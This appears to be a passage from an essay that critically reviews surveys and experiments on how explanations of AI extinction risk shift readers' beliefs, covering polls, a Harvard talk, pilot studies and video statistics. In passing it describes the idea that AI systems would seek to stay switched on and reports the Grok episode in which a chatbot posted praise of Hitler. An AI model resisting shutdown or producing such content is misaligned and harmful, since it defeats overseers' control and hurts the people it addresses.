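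One of the eleven arguments was a control. The pollsters introduced it, like the rest, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its text argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but only two of the genuine arguments did less to raise their estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness and cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. People can evidently call an argument compelling without being moved by it, which is a problem for any test that ranks messages by how compelling people find them.

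The order of the genuine arguments is not very reliable either. Each had about 45 readers, so the difference between 20 and 15 per cent is about two people. With that caveat, arguments about human activity getting out of hand, such as dangerous tools or change coming too fast, raised estimates more than arguments about AI as a powerful new agent with its own aims. The paperclip story belongs to the second kind.

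The Harvard book talk of March 2026 seems to have moved people further. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He then took questions for 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent among the 89 people whose before and after surveys they could match.

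That rise of 20 points exaggerates the change. People chose from seven bands, such as 40–60 per cent and 60–80 per cent, so the median jumps a whole band when a few people near the middle move up. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Sixty-one per cent of the audience did not change their answer, which is close to the figure in the AI Impacts poll. Among those who did, 29 went up and 6 went down, whereas the poll's movers split almost evenly.

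The highest figures come from a much shorter introduction. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which 100 people each read one of four texts on catastrophic AI risk. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, and afterwards 79 per cent reported being more concerned and 81 per cent more supportive of regulating AI. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, takes this to confirm that outreach is "highly tractable".

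Wilson surveyed participants only after they had read the text. The survey asked whether the text had affected their concern and offered five answers: less concerned, no change, and slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Someone answering at random would have had a 60 per cent chance of reporting more concern. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to 3, so random answers would average 1.0. The actual average was 1.50. There was no control group, and 20 of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family.

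### Newcomers and experts

At Harvard, the less people said they had known about the subject, the more they moved.

| Self-rated familiarity | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

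If people are learning something, newcomers should change their views most, because the arguments are new to them. That pattern also fits the earlier findings that stories and repetition have more effect on people without settled views. The fall among experts reflects only two people changing their minds. If people who change their minds are equally likely to move either way, both would move down one time in four.

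However, the survey measured familiarity only after the event. People whose estimates had just jumped might conclude that they had known little beforehand, which would produce some of the same pattern. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had gained clarity, but an hour with one persuasive speaker could also make people more certain without making them better informed. No survey question distinguished between these explanations.

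The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93 per cent already agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. About 180 people attended and 129 filled in the first survey, but 40 of those 129 have no matching second survey. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the measured shift is too large.

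### Machine-learning researchers as readers

Unlike most readers, researchers who build AI systems can judge the technical claims for themselves. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports a 2022 pilot in which about 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences read or watched eight introductions. They rated each for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

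The researchers preferred technical pieces written by machine-learning researchers. They ranked Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI* first, an essay by Ajeya Cotra second to last, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on AI systems that seek power last. Both the essay and the talk are popular among people who already worry about AI risk. In their comments, the researchers repeatedly asked for empirical evidence and for realism instead of speculation, and they disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear.

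People who write introductions may be poor judges of them. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about their own community, whose members joined after hearing warnings of mortal danger and so expect the same warnings to work on everyone else.

The ranking is rough. Everyone read the pieces in the same order, with the authors' names attached, so an early opinion could have affected later ratings. The second-placed item was a talk by Vael Gates, who helped run the pilot. Steinhardt's piece scored 5.7 out of 7 for how much people liked it, and Gates's talk scored 5.4. One reader calculated that such a gap would arise by chance about 29 per cent of the time.

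The pilot also did not measure whether anyone had changed their mind about the risk. One commenter noticed that the best-liked pieces were the least direct about extinction. Researchers may like a gentle introduction because it requires them to accept less, and may then work on a different problem from the one its author cared about. Another commenter objected to the premise that the arguments were right and only the presentation needed work, since researchers with relevant expertise might have good reasons to disagree.

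A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured whether reading changed beliefs. Severin Field randomly assigned AI experts to one of four short readings: a summary of the case for concern by the AI scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a control, a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. The experts found Russell's piece the most plausible. Aschenbrenner's scenario, like the *WIRED* article, had almost no effect on their beliefs.

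That result is weaker than it looks, because only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of size $d$, an experiment needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. With 22 people, $d$ has to be about 0.85, larger than nearly any effect of a short text. Field's survey can rule out a dramatic conversion but not the small or medium effects that other experiments on messages usually find.

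Field also found that 63 per cent of the experts had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (a correlation of −0.30) or that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

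Causation could just as easily run the other way, since people who are worried about AI read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. At Harvard, people's familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to the estimates they gave before the talk.

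### Citing experts and answering objections

Advocates often argue that people should worry about AI because experts do. In the AI Impacts polls, this was the least effective argument. Participants read that experts gave substantial weight, such as 5 per cent, to human extinction, but their own estimates averaged 24 per cent. A commenter suggested that this could explain the result, since someone who started at 20 per cent might reasonably lower their estimate after seeing the experts' figure.

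Of the four texts in Wilson's pilot, the one about experts' concern raised concern the second most but support for regulation the least. The Engagious focus groups also seemed more convinced by the Hugging Face break-in than by warnings from the heads of AI companies. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. After hearing about it, participants began to mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the new script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction.

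Who publishes the warning may matter as well. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, showed each of seven news items to 50 Americans. Concern on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by 1.5 points after items from *The Economist* and CNN, and by 0.9 and 0.7 after two from Fox News. More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with 55 and 62 per cent for Fox News in the two groups shown its items. But the items differed in much more than their publisher. The CNN and CNBC pieces featured professors arguing for a pause, while one Fox item covered the White House's response to concerns about AI. To test the effect of trust, the Observatory would have had to show the same article under different publishers' names.

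Counterarguments had a large effect in the first AI Impacts poll. The pollsters listed them under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 80 times. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. One reader found it embarrassing that merely including counterarguments could reverse the result, and proposed following each one with a reply so that people would understand more instead of less.

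The Harvard event came close to trying this. Kestin raised common objections, including that systems trained on human writing might be easier to align with human goals, and Soares could answer them on the spot. Estimates still rose, but the audience, length and setting also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### When the question shapes the answer

AI Impacts asked for estimates using either a text box, a slider or buttons showing ranges. Estimates changed much more with the slider, in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who saw buttons gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because options such as "under 1 per cent" and "1–5 per cent" made low answers seem more respectable.

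Answer buttons that each cover a range also magnify small changes of mind. AI Impacts counted each range as roughly its geometric mean, so "5–25 per cent" becomes $\sqrt{5 \times 25} \approx 11$ and "1–5 per cent" becomes about 2. Moving from the lower range to the higher one adds about nine points to a person's answer. If one participant in seven had done this and no one else had changed their answer, the average would have risen by 1.3 points, as it did in the main poll.

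People at Harvard answered the question under the assumption that companies would develop AI largely without outside interference. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this may have raised the answers. AI researchers who answered a similar question without that assumption in a 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5 per cent.

The Observatory's main measure raises a different problem. The Observatory asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years, showed them an article or video about AI, and asked again. Between about 30 and 52 per cent of participants gave AI more prominence the second time. They had just seen material about AI, so they could have listed it because it was easy to recall, without thinking it any more likely to cause extinction. In the same study, the average estimated chance of extinction from AI rose by between 4 and 11 points,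 the most after Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for AI development to be shut down.

The same question works better as a measure of what people think of unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of Americans who listed AI without reading anything first.

| Survey | Listed AI among three extinction risks |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
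| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The Observatory warns that some participants did not take the question seriously and that the 34 per cent means little by itself, though the rise probably means something. This share grew by 27 points over nearly four years of news, while a single article moved a similar share of its readers in a few minutes, so most of the article's immediate effect probably wears off. None of the studies described so far checked this by questioning people again later.

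Readers who can tell what answer a researcher hopes for may give it. The Harvard survey was anonymous, which reduces that pressure, but Wilson's question made the expected answer almost obvious. A control text like the one about AI-made music helps, because any rise after reading it must come from something other than the argument that AI is dangerous.

### Human-like wording

Critics often complain that writers describe AI as if it were a person. A 2026 experiment by Betty Li Hou and colleagues, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether this affects readers. They made two versions of each of several published explanations of chatbots and recommendation systems, keeping the facts the same. In one, nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them". The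 groups that read these versions had 718 participants after the researchers removed people who failed a reading test.

For nearly every outcome, including fear of losing control of AI, the combined data favoured the hypothesis that the two wordings had the same effect. Participants read seven or eight pages once, so the experiment did not test the effects of years of exposure to such language.

Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they had a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. But the evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about humans losing control, the main danger such texts are written to explain. Readers can apparently come to dislike AI more without taking in the specific claim about loss of control.

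Of the two clear results, the one about society is more solid than the one about safety testing. Hou and colleagues asked the question about society in the same words before and after the reading. For safety testing they used different questions the second time, always in the same order, so some of the fall could come from the questions. Participants also described a chatbot in slightly more human terms after reading the Doomsday packet, though the evidence for this was modest.

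### What simplification leaves out

Introductions get shorter because most readers will not read eight pages. A member of LessWrong who otherwise admired AI Impacts' summaries argued that some had become too short to convey their arguments. The summary of the "black box" argument, which did poorly in the polls, packed a whole theory of machine learning into one step, for instance, and only someone who already knew the theory would recognise it.

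The critic's rewrite made the argument in four steps: (1) people usually understand the machines they build; (2) machine learning, however, produces systems that give the desired results without anyone having told them how; (3) such systems can therefore behave in ways nobody expected; and (4) if they are powerful, the consequences could be catastrophic. The rewrite is longer, but readers can identify which step they doubt.

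A badly chosen example can mislead readers as much as a missing step in an explanation. A poster meant to explain the difference between narrow and general AI showed a narrow system learning chess and a general one inventing a chess program to use as a tool. One critic's partner concluded from it that general AI means an AI that makes chess AIs. The designer presumably meant to show a system that can do many things, but the poster showed it doing only one.

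People disagree about which simplifications are good. One AI Impacts summary asked whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. One critic found this needlessly strange, and suggested asking whether chimpanzees, which are stronger than people but end up in our zoos, are better off because a more intelligent species exists. One person who replied preferred the original because it makes the reader think about being the inventor. Another rejected both, arguing that apes did not invent humans and that evolution is too unlike the way companies train AI to show how AI will turn out.

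The critic's test was to imagine asking listeners to explain the idea back, and to consider what answer would prove they had understood. None of these studies asked real listeners for such an explanation. AI Impacts asked people whether they thought they understood the argument. Hou and colleagues tested comprehension, but used the scores to decide whose answers to discard.

### Watching, sharing and finishing

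Engagement is easier to measure than belief. Chana Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, compares two long videos by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. One dramatised the imagined future of the *AI 2027* scenario, and the other covered a real incident, the "MechaHitler" episode, in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began posting in praise of Hitler.

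| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Likes as a share of views | 4% | 5.7% |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |

The video about an imagined future reached more people, and viewers shared it more. Viewers watched a larger share of the video about a real incident, but it is unclear whether they watched it for longer. Dividing hours watched by views gives a little over nine minutes per view for both videos, while a commenter put the averages at about 10 minutes for the imagined future and 13.5 for the real incident.

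The gap in views may have little to do with one video depicting a scenario and the other a real case. *AI 2027* was already famous, and a BBC video about it also did unusually well. The scenario video was the debut of a new channel, and Messinger's team thought its ending was more moving. Some viewers called the scenario too speculative, and one critic complained that the video made no argument. The Grok video largely avoided the charge of being made up, but most complaints about it were that it was too hard or too soft on Musk.

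Messinger says the team has no good data on whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour. She guesses that an hour of watching is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading the charity's website. By that estimate, the 1.4 million hours watched are worth between about 4,700 and 470,000 reading hours.

Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch's *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* tries to be more precise, and scores channels by

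$$\text{adjusted minutes} = \text{minutes watched} \times \text{audience} \times \text{fidelity} \times \text{alignment}$$

per dollar spent. The three multipliers stand for the quality of the audience, how faithfully the video conveys its message, and how well that message matches what the scorers think is important. Fidelity comes closest to teaching, but it describes the video and not what viewers took from it. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects that minutes are the wrong starting point if the aim is to get people to act.

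Courses require far more commitment. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that 67 per cent of participants in an online course by the education charity BlueDot Impact attended the eighth session, and half completed a project, up from 36 per cent in the previous round. These people had already decided to spend months on the subject. Their persistence shows that some people want to study it in more depth, but it doesn't show what first interested them.

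### Changing only the example

The ideal experiment would give every reader the same introduction and vary only the example. Ward's comparison of individual victims with statistics came close, but its texts were short stories rather than full introductions. In Wilson's pilot, each text made a different argument, so the effect of the example can't be isolated.

| Text | Average time | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
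|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' concern | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI that takes its goals literally | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Analogy with an eight-year-old | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Story of gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

Wilson suggests that the story may be especially effective. It came first on both measures, but it was also the text people spent longest on, and the differences among the four were not statistically significant. Wilson nevertheless calls the effect on concern "medium", on the strength of a statistic called Cohen's $f$. For $k$ groups and $N$ people,

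$$f = \sqrt{\frac{F\,(k-1)}{N-k}}$$

where $F$ compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and is about 1 when the groups do not really differ. With four texts and 100 people, $F = 1$ gives $f \approx 0.18$. Wilson's values were 0.23 for concern and 0.18 for regulation, so four copies of the same text would have scored nearly as well. The statistic also measures how much the texts differed from one another, not how much reading any of them did.

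*What concerns people about AI* reports an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems, from low-quality AI content to superintelligence. Half saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half saw the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples. This design is closer to the ideal because, with 16 topics, the result does not depend on one story. But the longer descriptions add explanation and length as well as examples, so any of the three could cause a difference between the halves. Isolating the effect of the examples would take a third group that reads descriptions of the same length without them.

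Such an experiment would also have to be large. If swapping one example for another makes about as much difference as the victims in Ward's study did, an effect of roughly 0.11, each version would need about 1,300 readers, compared with the 25 Wilson had for each text.
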